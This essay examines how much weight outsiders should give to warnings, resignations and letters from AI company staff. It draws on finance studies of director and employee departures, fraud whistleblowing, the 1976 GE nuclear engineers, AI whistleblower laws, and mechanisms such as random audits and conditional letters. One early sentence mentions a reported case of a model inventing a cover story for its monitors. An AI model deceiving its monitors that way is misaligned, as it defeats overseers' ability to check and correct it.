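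Anthropic also publishes warnings itself. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* noted that the company's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors. But lawyers put risks in a prospectus mainly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. Amodei has pointed to decisions that cost Anthropic more, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, though he acknowledged that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* agreed that the decisions came at substantial cost but argued that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

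The marketing explanation works best for statements that praise a model's power, blame nobody and have the employer's approval. It could account for some executives' speeches about superintelligence, an anonymous hint that an unreleased model is astonishing, and part of the companies' support for "Pacing the Frontier", which brought publicity and required little of them.

The view that warnings are marketing can't easily account for people whose warnings harm their employer or themselves. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power made OpenAI look unreliable rather than powerful. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three dismissed researchers accused the company of punishing people who put safety first. The Axios sources who called their executives out of touch or wanted to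 stop training altogether were not helping to sell anything either.

A commercially motivated warning can still be true. If an OpenAI employee hoped to profit by saying that a model had invented a cover story for its monitors, the test logs would still show whether the model had done so.

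## How insiders' warnings have fared in other industries

A test log can establish what one model did, but most warnings reach the public without one. An outsider then wants to know the base rate, or how often similar warnings elsewhere have proved right. Frontier AI developers are too few and too new for anyone to estimate that rate from their history. Finance researchers, however, have studied large samples of departing directors, departing employees and whistleblowers, and checked what happened to their companies afterwards.

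### Directors who leave without complaint

Independent directors sit on a company's board but don't work for the company. They see internal documents, and their reputations suffer if a scandal breaks while they serve. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) covers the directors of 2,282 firms from 1999 to 2010.

Most of the 7,154 departures were routine, often because the director had reached retirement age. To find the others, the researchers built a statistical model that estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, attendance, other jobs and the firm's recent results. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had put that chance above 75%, and about 30% of departures qualified. The table shows what happened in the next 12 months.

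| Event | Usual frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| The firm corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| The share price falls by an extreme amount in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors receive badly | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Departures that the model forecast did not predict any of these outcomes. Surprise departures had a statistically reliable but small effect. If a surprise departure raises the chance of a bad event from 18.8% to 21.9%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an observer who thought there was a 20% chance of trouble should raise that estimate to about 23%.

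A surprise departure might harm a company by depriving its board of a good director, or it might happen because the director sees trouble coming. To distinguish these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who died in office, since a death also removes a director but not because the director foresaw trouble. Profits did not clearly worsen after these deaths, and bad events overall did not clearly become more common, which suggests that the directors who left unexpectedly did so because of what they foresaw. The sample of deaths is small and the estimates are imprecise. The researchers also could not rule out that losing a director itself caused extreme falls in the share price.

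The departing directors rarely admitted to any concern. The researchers examined 361 departures that companies announced without other important news at the same time. Only two of the directors in this group who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Most of the others gave no reason, or a personal one such as too many commitments. Investors were somewhat suspicious anyway, and share prices fell by an average of 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcement of a surprise departure.

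The study's main weakness is that "surprise" covers every departure the model failed to predict. A director who left because of illness counts the same as one who left after reading an alarming audit. The ratio for the second kind of director is probably well above 1.2, but outsiders usually can't tell the two kinds apart. They have the same problem when an AI researcher leaves and says nothing.

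### Directors who criticise the company as they go

For *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010), Dewally and Peck searched the press from 1990 to 2003 for announcements that outside directors had resigned, and found 52 with full data. In 26 of them, the director said they were busy or gave a similar personal reason. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflicts. Most of these involved complaints about management or trouble at the company, but the group also includes directors who declined to explain their resignation. For comparison, the researchers randomly picked 52 firms where a director had left without a press announcement.

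Firms whose directors left over a conflict were in much worse condition. In the year before the resignation, 54% of them reported a loss, compared with 38% of the firms whose directors said they were busy and 8% of those whose directors left quietly. The accounts of the firms with conflicts also showed a pattern that can indicate managers are making profits look better than they are. Directors who left over a conflict were more likely to work in finance and to sit on the committees that oversee the accounts or set executives' pay, so they were well placed to see the problems. Another outside director typically resigned at the same time, which makes a purely personal quarrel less likely.

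Shares in these firms fell by about 3% over the three days around the announcement. But the losses were already public and the shares had done far worse than the market over the previous year, so the resignation confirmed trouble that investors could partly see. Investors learned more from it about the accounts, which are harder for outsiders to judge.

Dewally and Peck concluded that public criticism pushes boards to act. Firms replaced their chief executive or other top managers after 58% of the conflict resignations, compared with 4% of the quiet departures. Over six months, the shares beat the market by an average of 28%.

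That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. With so few firms, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance (the p-value is 0.09), and after 12 months the average gain was under 4%. Shares that have fallen a long way also tend to recover somewhat, whatever the directors do. Seven of the firms left the stock exchange within six months, all of them after conflicts, and at least two had filed for bankruptcy. The researchers assumed that these firms matched the market in the missing months, which probably overstates the returns of the bankrupt ones.

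The study can't supply a base rate for public protest either, because it included only resignations reported in a newspaper and dropped most of the initial 290 for lack of data. The direction of the result is still useful. Directors who complained in public had usually left firms with real problems, and most of those who said they were too busy seem to have given their real reason.

### What ordinary employees' departures predict

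Employees see a company's work every day, while its directors attend perhaps a dozen meetings a year. In *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns* (2020), Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu collected the LinkedIn profiles of about a million people who had worked for large American companies between 1985 and 2016. For each company and month, they calculated net departures (people who left minus people who joined) as a share of the number employed at the start of the month.

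The study then tested a strategy of buying shares each month in the quarter of companies that had kept or gained the most staff, and betting against the quarter that had lost the most. This strategy would have earned about 0.42% a month, or 5% a year, more than standard risk models predict. Professional analysts also tended to overestimate the future profits of companies that were losing staff.

The departures of engineers, scientists and middle managers were highly predictive, and those of other groups less so. The effect was larger at companies that outsiders find hard to assess. In the three years after a company first sold shares to the public, the same strategy earned about 1.1% a month. Both results fit the idea that staff close to the work know something investors don't.

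The researchers also wrote to 2,500 people in the sample and asked those who had left a job why they left. Many of the roughly 400 who replied said their employer's prospects had been a major factor. However, people recalling an old decision may credit themselves with foresight they didn't have, and 84% of those contacted did not reply.

The monthly difference of 0.42% appears only when averaged across hundreds of companies and many years. A single share often moves by more than that in a day, so one company's figures would be poor evidence about that company. The counts of leavers are also rough, because people write their own profiles, the researchers found those profiles through search engines, and the average company in the sample had only about four recorded leavers a month. Some leavers had presumably lost their jobs because managers expected a bad year. Agrawal and colleagues argued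 that this was not the main explanation for the difference, because executives' own share dealings did not follow the same pattern.

The larger difficulty for an observer of AI developers is that the study measures profit. A developer that shortened its safety tests might well earn more the following year, so its share price could rise after many employees left over the change.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

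Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed large frauds. They started with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with assets of at least $750 million, and excluded cases that were dismissed or settled cheaply. This left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each to identify the person or organisation that first exposed it.

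"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" examines how frauds at large US companies came to light. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%. The paper attributes the employees' share to their coming across evidence in their work, whereas an outside investigator has to look for it.

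Employees who reported fraud often suffered for it. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said they had been dismissed, pressed to resign or given substantially different duties, and many said they would not do it again. The 82% is based on roughly 15 people, since employees exposed only about 26 of the frauds. It also leaves out employees who stayed quiet because they feared the consequences, so it probably understates how badly a typical employee would have fared.

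Judging by these figures, employees' silence is very little reassurance that a company is honest. In 83% of the cases, employees were not the first to expose the fraud, although in a large company some of them must usually have noticed something. Even if employees never accused honest companies of fraud, their silence would lower the odds of fraud by only 17%.

The study can't show how much weight an allegation deserves, because that depends on how often employees accuse companies that have done nothing wrong. The researchers started with 2,171 lawsuits and kept about a tenth. They excluded smaller and foreign firms and deliberately removed weak cases, which was sensible for their purpose. This left the employees who were probably right and removed almost all of those who were mistaken.

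### Whether cheaper dissent is noisier

In the model of a single insider, making it easier to speak out made each protest weaker evidence, because more people at safe companies spoke. Whether this happens in practice matters to anyone who wants to protect dissenters.

The US False Claims Act provides something close to a test of whether rewards lead more employees to expose fraud. Under the act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. On the same generous assumption as before, silence from employees would multiply the odds of fraud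 by 0.59 in health care and by about 0.86 elsewhere.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues reported that rewards affected detection "without increasing frivolous suits". Such suits should have increased if rewards mainly attracted opportunists. The researchers saw this result as a reason to offer rewards more widely for reporting corporate fraud.

But this kind of reward pays only if the government recovers money, so an employee with good evidence can expect to gain much more than one with a vague suspicion. That difference meets Spence's condition for an informative signal. A general fund for AI researchers who resign in protest would not create the same difference, since it would help careful and careless critics equally.

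Unemployment benefits are closer to such a fund, because they soften the loss of a job whether or not the worker's complaint was justified. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained to the federal workplace safety inspectorate more often when American states made these benefits more generous. States may change their benefits when local jobs and working conditions are changing too, which is a weakness of the study's design.

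More complaints can mean more information or more noise, and to tell which, an observer needs to know what share of the additional complaints inspectors upheld. Suppose inspectors uphold 30 of 100 complaints, and higher benefits raise the total to 120. If they now uphold 36, the additional complaints are as reliable as the old ones. If they uphold 31, the number upheld has still risen, but only one of the 20 additional complaints was upheld.

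Legal protection for whistleblowers may have little effect. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed who exposed fraud, though their data ended only two years later.

The evidence on rewards does not support the fear that easier dissent must be less reliable. However, that evidence comes from a system in which courts examine the claims. Workplace inspectors can likewise visit a factory and look at the machine. Nobody checks most public statements about unreleased AI models, so making dissent easier there could still produce more unreliable warnings.

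### Three nuclear engineers at General Electric

Parts of the same warning can fare differently, as they did in the best-known case of engineers resigning together over safety. On 2 February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and publicly explained why. All three were managers with more than 15 years at the company. Later that month they testified before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear power for Congress.

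Their most specific charge concerned the Mark I, a containment structure that General Electric had designed in the 1960s to hold in radioactive material if a reactor failed. Steam from a broken pipe rushes into a ring-shaped pool of water and condenses, so the structure can be smaller and cheaper. The original designers had not fully allowed for the force with which air and steam would hit the water and the steel around it. Bridenbaugh, who had managed the company's review of this problem, believed the plants should close until the analysis was complete.

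The three also made a much broader claim. They told the committee that the combined effect of the many defects in the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants made a serious accident certain, and that only the time and place were unknown.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, examined the charges and answered them before the committee. It had already written to the plants' owners about the Mark I problem in 1975. In a 1977 review, its staff agreed that the newly recognised forces had reduced the margin of safety, but concluded that the plants could keep running while engineers worked on a permanent solution. In 1980 the commission specified the forces that each containment had to withstand, and the owners strengthened the structures.

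| What the engineers said | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The Mark I design had neglected important forces | Upheld; owners had to modify the plants |
| Plants with the Mark I should close until the analysis was complete | Rejected; they kept running during the repairs |
| A serious accident was certain | Never settled as stated, since the engineers gave no date |

Later accidents did not settle the third claim. The reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had a different maker and a different type of containment. In 2011 three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima in Japan and released radioactive material. Many people then remembered the three engineers. But the tsunami had left those reactors without power and cooling for days, whereas Bridenbaugh's team had studied the danger of a sudden rush of steam. The accident supports a general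 worry about the small Mark I containment more than it supports the specific charge of 1976.

The engineers' motives were mixed. They gave up senior posts in the only industry they knew well. They also campaigned for Proposition 15, a measure to restrict nuclear power that California voters rejected by about two to one that June, and later ran a consulting firm that advised on nuclear safety. Dismissing them as campaigners in 1976 would have been a mistake, because they were right about the containment. But anyone who believed everything they said because of what they had sacrificed would have expected the regulator to close plants, and it had them repaired instead.

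The regulator learned little new about the Mark I from the resignations, but members of Congress and the public learned that it had a defect, and that a manager who had studied the defect thought it serious enough to justify closing the plants.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

Most people's idea of a whistleblower comes from a few famous cases, which are a poor guide to how often warnings are correct. A warning that comes before a disaster gets into books and films, but when nothing happens, people usually forget both the warning and the person who gave it.

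Suppose insiders in an industry give 200 serious warnings, of which 20 are right. Journalists later write books about 15 of the 20 and about 3 of the 180 that were wrong. Readers of those books would find that the insider was right in 15 of 18 cases, or 83%, when only 10% of all the warnings were right.

People also misremember what famous whistleblowers did. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the Enron whistleblower, but when Dyck and colleagues traced the order of events, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with the exposure, because the scandal was already coming out when she spoke. They did not deny that people like her add important details. But if the public remembers only the insiders, it will overestimate how often they are the first to reveal a fraud.

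Some useful warnings are also forgotten. If managers heed a warning and fix the problem, no disaster follows and the warning may look exaggerated. Nobody knows whether the strengthened containments prevented an accident in the United States. The study of fraud also omits schemes that companies stopped before outsiders heard of them, and employees may have prompted some of those corrections. The share of warnings that are useful is therefore unknown, and we can't assume it is lower than the famous cases suggest.

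Choosing cases before knowing how they ended can avoid much of the problem. Fahlenbrach and colleagues did this by counting every departure in their sample, including the thousands after which nothing went wrong. This is partly why their result is much less dramatic than the whistleblower stories told in films.

### How far this applies to AI developers

The outcomes in these studies became known when a company corrected its accounts or settled a lawsuit, usually within a few years. Researchers could then see who had warned of trouble. Some claims about AI developers could also be checked against records, such as a claim that managers shortened a test. Jacob Coxon's fear that AI will escape human control may never be tested in this way, because if developers slow down, nobody will know what would have happened otherwise.

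AI developers also differ from employers in other industries because many of their researchers already thought the technology could be catastrophic before they joined. Hardly anyone becomes an accountant out of fear that all companies are fraudulent. Committed dissenters are therefore probably more common at AI developers, which weakens a general warning about AI as evidence, but not a precise claim about a test.

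Fraud also has a legal definition, while experts still disagree about what makes an AI model too dangerous to release. Two AI researchers can accept the same test results and disagree about whether the company acted badly, whereas an auditor and an employee may dispute whether revenue was real but agree that inventing it would be wrong.

There are also too few AI developers for anyone to estimate the effect among them directly. In Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample, surprise departures of directors occurred in about 13% of company-years. At that rate, five AI developers would produce about two such company-years every three years, while detecting a rise in bad events from 18.8% to 21.9% takes thousands of company-years. Figures from other industries can therefore serve only as a starting point, which an observer has to adjust by argument.

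Staff close to the relevant work tend to know more, whether they sit on an audit committee or write software. This should also hold for AI, since nothing about AI makes it less likely. The exact ratios should carry over much less well. A ratio of 1.2 for a director's unexplained exit is little help in assessing a warning from a safety researcher who resigns in protest and names the test that managers skipped.

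## Making staff dissent more informative

Lawmakers, companies and employees can all take measures that make staff dissent more informative. Each measure changes how much insiders risk by speaking, whether anyone can check what they say, or who hears it. The result may be more reports, better reports (more often right, or with details that someone can verify), or both.

Reducing the deterrent to speaking tends, on its own, to produce more reports but make each one weaker evidence. In the earlier model of one insider, cutting the deterrent from 2 to 1 raised the share who speak at an unsafe developer from 50% to 84%, but the likelihood ratio fell from 22 to 5. If an investigator looked into every report and upheld 90% of those from unsafe developers and 5% of those from safe ones, the results would improve. With the deterrent at 1, the investigator would uphold a report from 76% of insiders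 at an unsafe developer and 0.8% at a safe one, a ratio of about 95. A weaker deterrent with an investigator therefore finds more of the unsafe developers than a stronger deterrent without one, and is also more reliable.

### Three laws, and dangers that are not illegal

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, has protected some whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

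The third measure is a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In late September 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members amend a bill. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to start again.

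| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, though national laws may lag | Still a bill |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report a breach of the law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, if EU law governs the relationship | Employees and contractors, current and former |
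| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The company's own channel or a public authority | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act |
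| Statements to the press or public | No explicit protection | Protection under certain conditions | No protection |
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific |

Many of the dangers that AI staff worry about don't break any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch pointed out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that ordinary whistleblower laws had not helped the signatories of "A Right to Warn" because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

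California covers such risks only if they are extreme. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also escape control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone create a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* noted that this excludes even very large cyberattacks if a person directs them. It also warned that the threshold might discourage reports, because an employee can rarely work out how many people a new kind of risk would harm.

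SB 53 may do more good by making certain lapses illegal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must now follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The law protects any of their employees, whatever their job, who report a breach of these duties to the authorities. An employee no longer has to show that a skipped test was dangerous, only that they had good reason to believe the company had broken its published rules. That should lead to better reports, because an investigator can check the company's conduct against what it published.

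The EU directive also goes somewhat beyond illegal acts, since it defines breaches to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules". But several member states left this part out of their national laws, according to a review on EU Monitor. Koivula and Koch explained in a guide for whistleblowers that it is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only when a company uses a model internally. This uncertainty could matter a great deal, because the employees who spoke to Axios in November were worried about unreleased models.

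The US bill has the broadest wording. It would protect someone who reported that a developer had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, even if the developer had broken no law. A general fear about where AI is heading would probably not qualify, because it is not specific.

### Who is left out, and who receives the report

SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law only when they come from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI said this could mean a small safety team or a large share of the staff, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors who test models and outside evaluation firms have no protection, although Bommasani and colleagues had recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*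 (Winshell, 2025) criticised the limits on who qualifies. LawAI criticised them too, but judged the law a partial success.

EU law covers a much wider range of people, but most frontier AI developers have their headquarters outside Europe. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports AI insiders, explains that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a contract governed by California law could therefore send a report to the AI Office and still have no EU protection against dismissal.

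A case from January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the executive's concerns would probably not amount to a catastrophic risk, so this rule might not help someone in her position unless she had reported a breach of the law.

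Protection also reduces the expected cost of speaking out only to the extent that employees can recover what they lose. If a court would restore everything in 60% of cases, an expected loss of $100,000 in shares falls to $40,000. The US bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, but it does not mention shares. California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, so a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent.

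None of the three laws would straightforwardly protect a post on X or an interview with Axios. EU law protects people who go public only in some cases, such as when an authority hasn't responded properly to their report within three months (sometimes six), or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A proposal from the AI Whistleblower Initiative would add similar last-resort protection to the US bill. Protection on these terms should improve reports as well as permit more of them, because insiders would usually have to go first to someone who can check the claim.

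Protecting whistleblowers is of little use if the body that receives their reports can't act on them. LawAI pointed out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is lawful, and that the state office that collects incident reports has no clear power to make companies change anything. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can enforce the AI Act. It promises to tell people who use its reporting tool within 14 working days whether it can handle their case, and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

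These laws may not produce many more reports, since Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the 2002 protections changed who exposed corporate fraud. They are more likely to improve the reports people make. All three require reasonable grounds for a belief, which an employee with a test log can show more easily than one with a vague suspicion.

### Company policies and a formal right to disagree

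SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send whoever made a report a monthly update on its investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. LawAI warned that companies may still be able to work out who wrote a report, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

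An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but has a claim against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who honestly reported a weak suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and their job without having a claim under this section.

Publishing the whistleblowing policy would let staff read it before they need it and let outsiders see who receives the reports. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. In a mid-2025 assessment of seven developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. That finding predates SB 53. A published policy doesn't show that staff trust it, so a company could also publish how many reports it received, how many it upheld and how long it took to handle them. If a company with thousands of staff received no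 reports, that would suggest that staff with concerns weren't using the channel, since even a careful company makes mistakes.

Companies can also limit non-disparagement terms. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy that such terms would not stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the terms existed. OpenAI's secret exit agreements had shown that the second promise matters to outsiders as much as the first. A developer could go further and publish its standard contracts. This would do little harm to a company with nothing to hide, but one with a gagging clause would have to remove or explain it.

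Complaints about retaliation or lawbreaking need a different procedure from technical disagreements, in which nobody need have done anything wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had formal channels for disagreement among its own staff. An employee who objects to a draft can decline to approve it and put the reasons in writing, and the manager responsible has to answer before signing. If the agency has already adopted a position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". The procedure has worked roughly as follows:

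1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee sets out in writing the agency's position, the objection and the possible consequences.
3. An official who runs the programme checks that the submission qualifies.
4. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision. The employee can suggest candidates for one of the places.
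5. The panel interviews the employee and others, reads the documents and writes a report.
6. The senior manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
7. The employee can appeal to a higher official.
8. The agency keeps the record and can publish it, with sensitive details removed, if the employee wishes.

An evaluator at an AI developer might disagree with a finding that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. A panel from other teams could read the test logs, and the board could hear an appeal. A written objection before the release decision would be more useful than this full procedure, which can take months, because developers release models quickly. The objection and a reply would go to the people approving the release, and a regulator could later read both.

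A channel for filing technical objections should produce more of them, because filing one becomes an ordinary part of the job. The objections should also be better, because employees must state a technical claim that colleagues will examine. However, the process could become an empty formality if managers always reject the objections. Outsiders could check for this if the company published how often a panel had changed a decision.

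### When following up a report exposes its author

A confidential channel can reveal who used it even if nobody leaks a name. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a manager can't see whether an employee has reported misconduct, but can see whether an investigator then acts. If the investigator acts after every report and never otherwise, the manager can infer from any action that the employee reported. The manager can therefore threaten in advance to retaliate. If the threat works, the employee doesn't report and the manager never has to carry it out.

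Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the investigator's response less predictable. Suppose only one evaluator could know that a manager is skipping tests. If the board audits only after a report, the manager can be certain from an audit that the evaluator reported the problem.

Now suppose the board audits after 80% of reports and also, at random, in 20% of the quarters without a report. Over 100 quarters, the manager would expect 8 audits after 10 reports, and 18 audits in the 90 quarters without a report. Only 8 of the 26 audits, or 31%, would follow a report, so a manager who blamed the evaluator for an audit would be wrong more often than not.

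The random audits also make threats expensive. Suppose an audit costs the manager $50,000 and dismissing the evaluator costs another $200,000. The manager threatens to dismiss the evaluator after any audit, so an evaluator who would otherwise report the problem stays silent.

| | Audit only after a report | Unpredictable audits |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's expected cost with the threat | $0 | 20% of $250,000 = $50,000 |
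| Manager's expected cost without the threat | $50,000 | 80% of $50,000 = $40,000 |
| Does the threat pay? | Yes | No |

With unpredictable audits, the manager would sometimes have to dismiss an evaluator who had kept quiet, and does better by making no threat.

A board can hardly ignore a fifth of all reports about a dangerous release, and in this example it doesn't have to. If it follows up every report and audits a random 25% of the quarters without one, the threat costs the manager $62,500 and silence would save only $50,000, so the protection remains. But random audits take staff time, and the manager must believe that the board will carry them out.

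Outside assessors could protect sources in the same way by interviewing every member of a team on a regular schedule. If an assessor then asked the company about a skipped test, the question would not reveal that someone had requested an interview. This mainly reduces the risk of reporting for staff at companies that would retaliate, so it should bring more reports from the places where they are most needed.

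### Surveys and letters that wait for enough names

An anonymous survey can show how common a view is, unlike a resignation or a list of names. Its value depends heavily on the response rate. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 technical staff answer, and 180 of them say a recent release was rushed. Depending on what the other 700 think, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. If 900 answer and 540 say so, the true share must be between 54% and 64%.

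Staff surveys are more useful when the questions are about events rather than mood. Staff could answer "Did your team skip a required test in the past six months?" from what they may have seen, while answers to "Are you worried about AI?" would mostly show what kind of people the company hires. An independent body should run the survey, ask the same questions at every developer, and withhold results for teams so small that a manager could guess who had answered.

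Even anonymous respondents may fear that someone will trace their answers. A method called randomised response gives them more protection. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so anyone who says "yes" may just be following the coin. If 60% of a large group say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of that half, and of the whole group, would truthfully answer "yes". The coin flips make the estimate less precise, which is a serious problem in a team of 15.

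*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses a letter that stays secret until enough people have signed it. Unlike a survey, such a letter can produce people who will testify. The organiser sets the text, who may sign and the threshold, for example 200 signatures. An administrator checks each signature and keeps it private. The administrator publishes all the names together once the letter reaches the threshold, and if it falls short, nobody else learns who signed.

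| Method | What outsiders see | What it costs if few take part |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | An estimate of how many agree | Little |
| Verified poll | A certified count of eligible people who agree | Little |
| Ordinary open letter | Every name | The few who signed stand alone |
| Conditional letter | Every name if enough sign, otherwise none | The effort of signing and the risk of a leak |

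In Cashman's model, retaliation against each signatory falls as the list grows. Some people, whom he calls the vanguard, will sign in any case. The others don't know exactly how favourable conditions are and have to guess what everyone else will do. The conditional letter removes the danger of being named on a short list, but signing still takes effort, even if the letter fails. It therefore helps only if signing is easy, the threshold is within reach, and a list of that size protects the people on it.

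In the paper's numerical example, staff join an ordinary letter when conditions reach 0.643 on the model's scale and a conditional letter when they reach 0.618, so the gain in this example is modest. The result is purely theoretical, and at a real company who signs matters as well as how many sign. A list with three vice presidents probably protects a junior engineer better than a longer list of junior engineers.

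Cashman considers two other ways conditional letters can fail. A false organiser may collect names to leak them, so people need to trust the administrator or an encryption system that does the same job. Some people may also sign in bad faith and withdraw as soon as the letter appears. If up to 10% might do so and signatories need 200 names to be safe, the threshold should be 223, which would still leave at least 200 after the withdrawals.

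Signatures on a conditional letter should be more independent than those on an ordinary one, which is a clear advantage for an observer. Nobody can see who has already signed, so fewer people will sign just because a popular colleague did. However, the count still includes the vanguard, and the public doesn't see letters that fail. Organisers could circulate ten versions and publish only the one that succeeded, so a published letter should state how many others they tried.

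Psst, a service described by Koivula and Koch, already offers a small-scale version of this idea. Insiders can deposit encrypted information and choose to hear from the service only if other people raise similar concerns. Two employees who each hold part of the evidence could then find each other without first going public.

### Resignation conditions and unions

Staff could also say in advance what would make them leave. An evaluator might promise to resign if a model crossed the company's danger threshold and the company released it without the safeguards its policy requires. If the evaluator then left for that reason, outsiders would know which event to investigate, which most resignation letters don't make clear. Many employees could sign the same promise, with a third party holding the names and telling the company only how many had signed.

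The condition for leaving has to be precise, or a company could avoid triggering it by changing a definition. A neutral person could judge whether the event had happened, but would need access to the company's records. The event also has to be serious enough for people to leave over it, and likely to happen while leaving could still make a difference.

Critics doubt that many people would keep such a promise. Researchers may lose millions of dollars in unvested shares, and those on work visas may also lose the right to stay in the country. The strongest precedent, the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, doesn't remove this doubt, because its signatories had jobs waiting at Microsoft.

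Losing even a few people who are hard to replace can hurt a company. Suppose 30 such specialists sign, and the company thinks each has only a 20% chance of leaving. It should expect to lose six, and if they decide independently, the chance that nobody leaves is about 0.1%. Their decisions would not be independent, because each is more likely to stay if the others do. But managers who don't know which of the 30 are bluffing still have reason to be careful.

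Funders could make leaving easier by offering bridge jobs, or companies could let shares keep vesting after a resignation on agreed grounds. Each departure would then be weaker evidence of conviction, but that would matter less if the agreed grounds were a breach that outsiders could check directly.

Unions could help, though American law limits what they can do about safety. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business strategy, which would include most decisions to train or release a model. The law excludes supervisors, including some team leaders, and lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. Employees in other countries have different rights. Staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried to unionise over military contracts, and some have discussed "research strikes".

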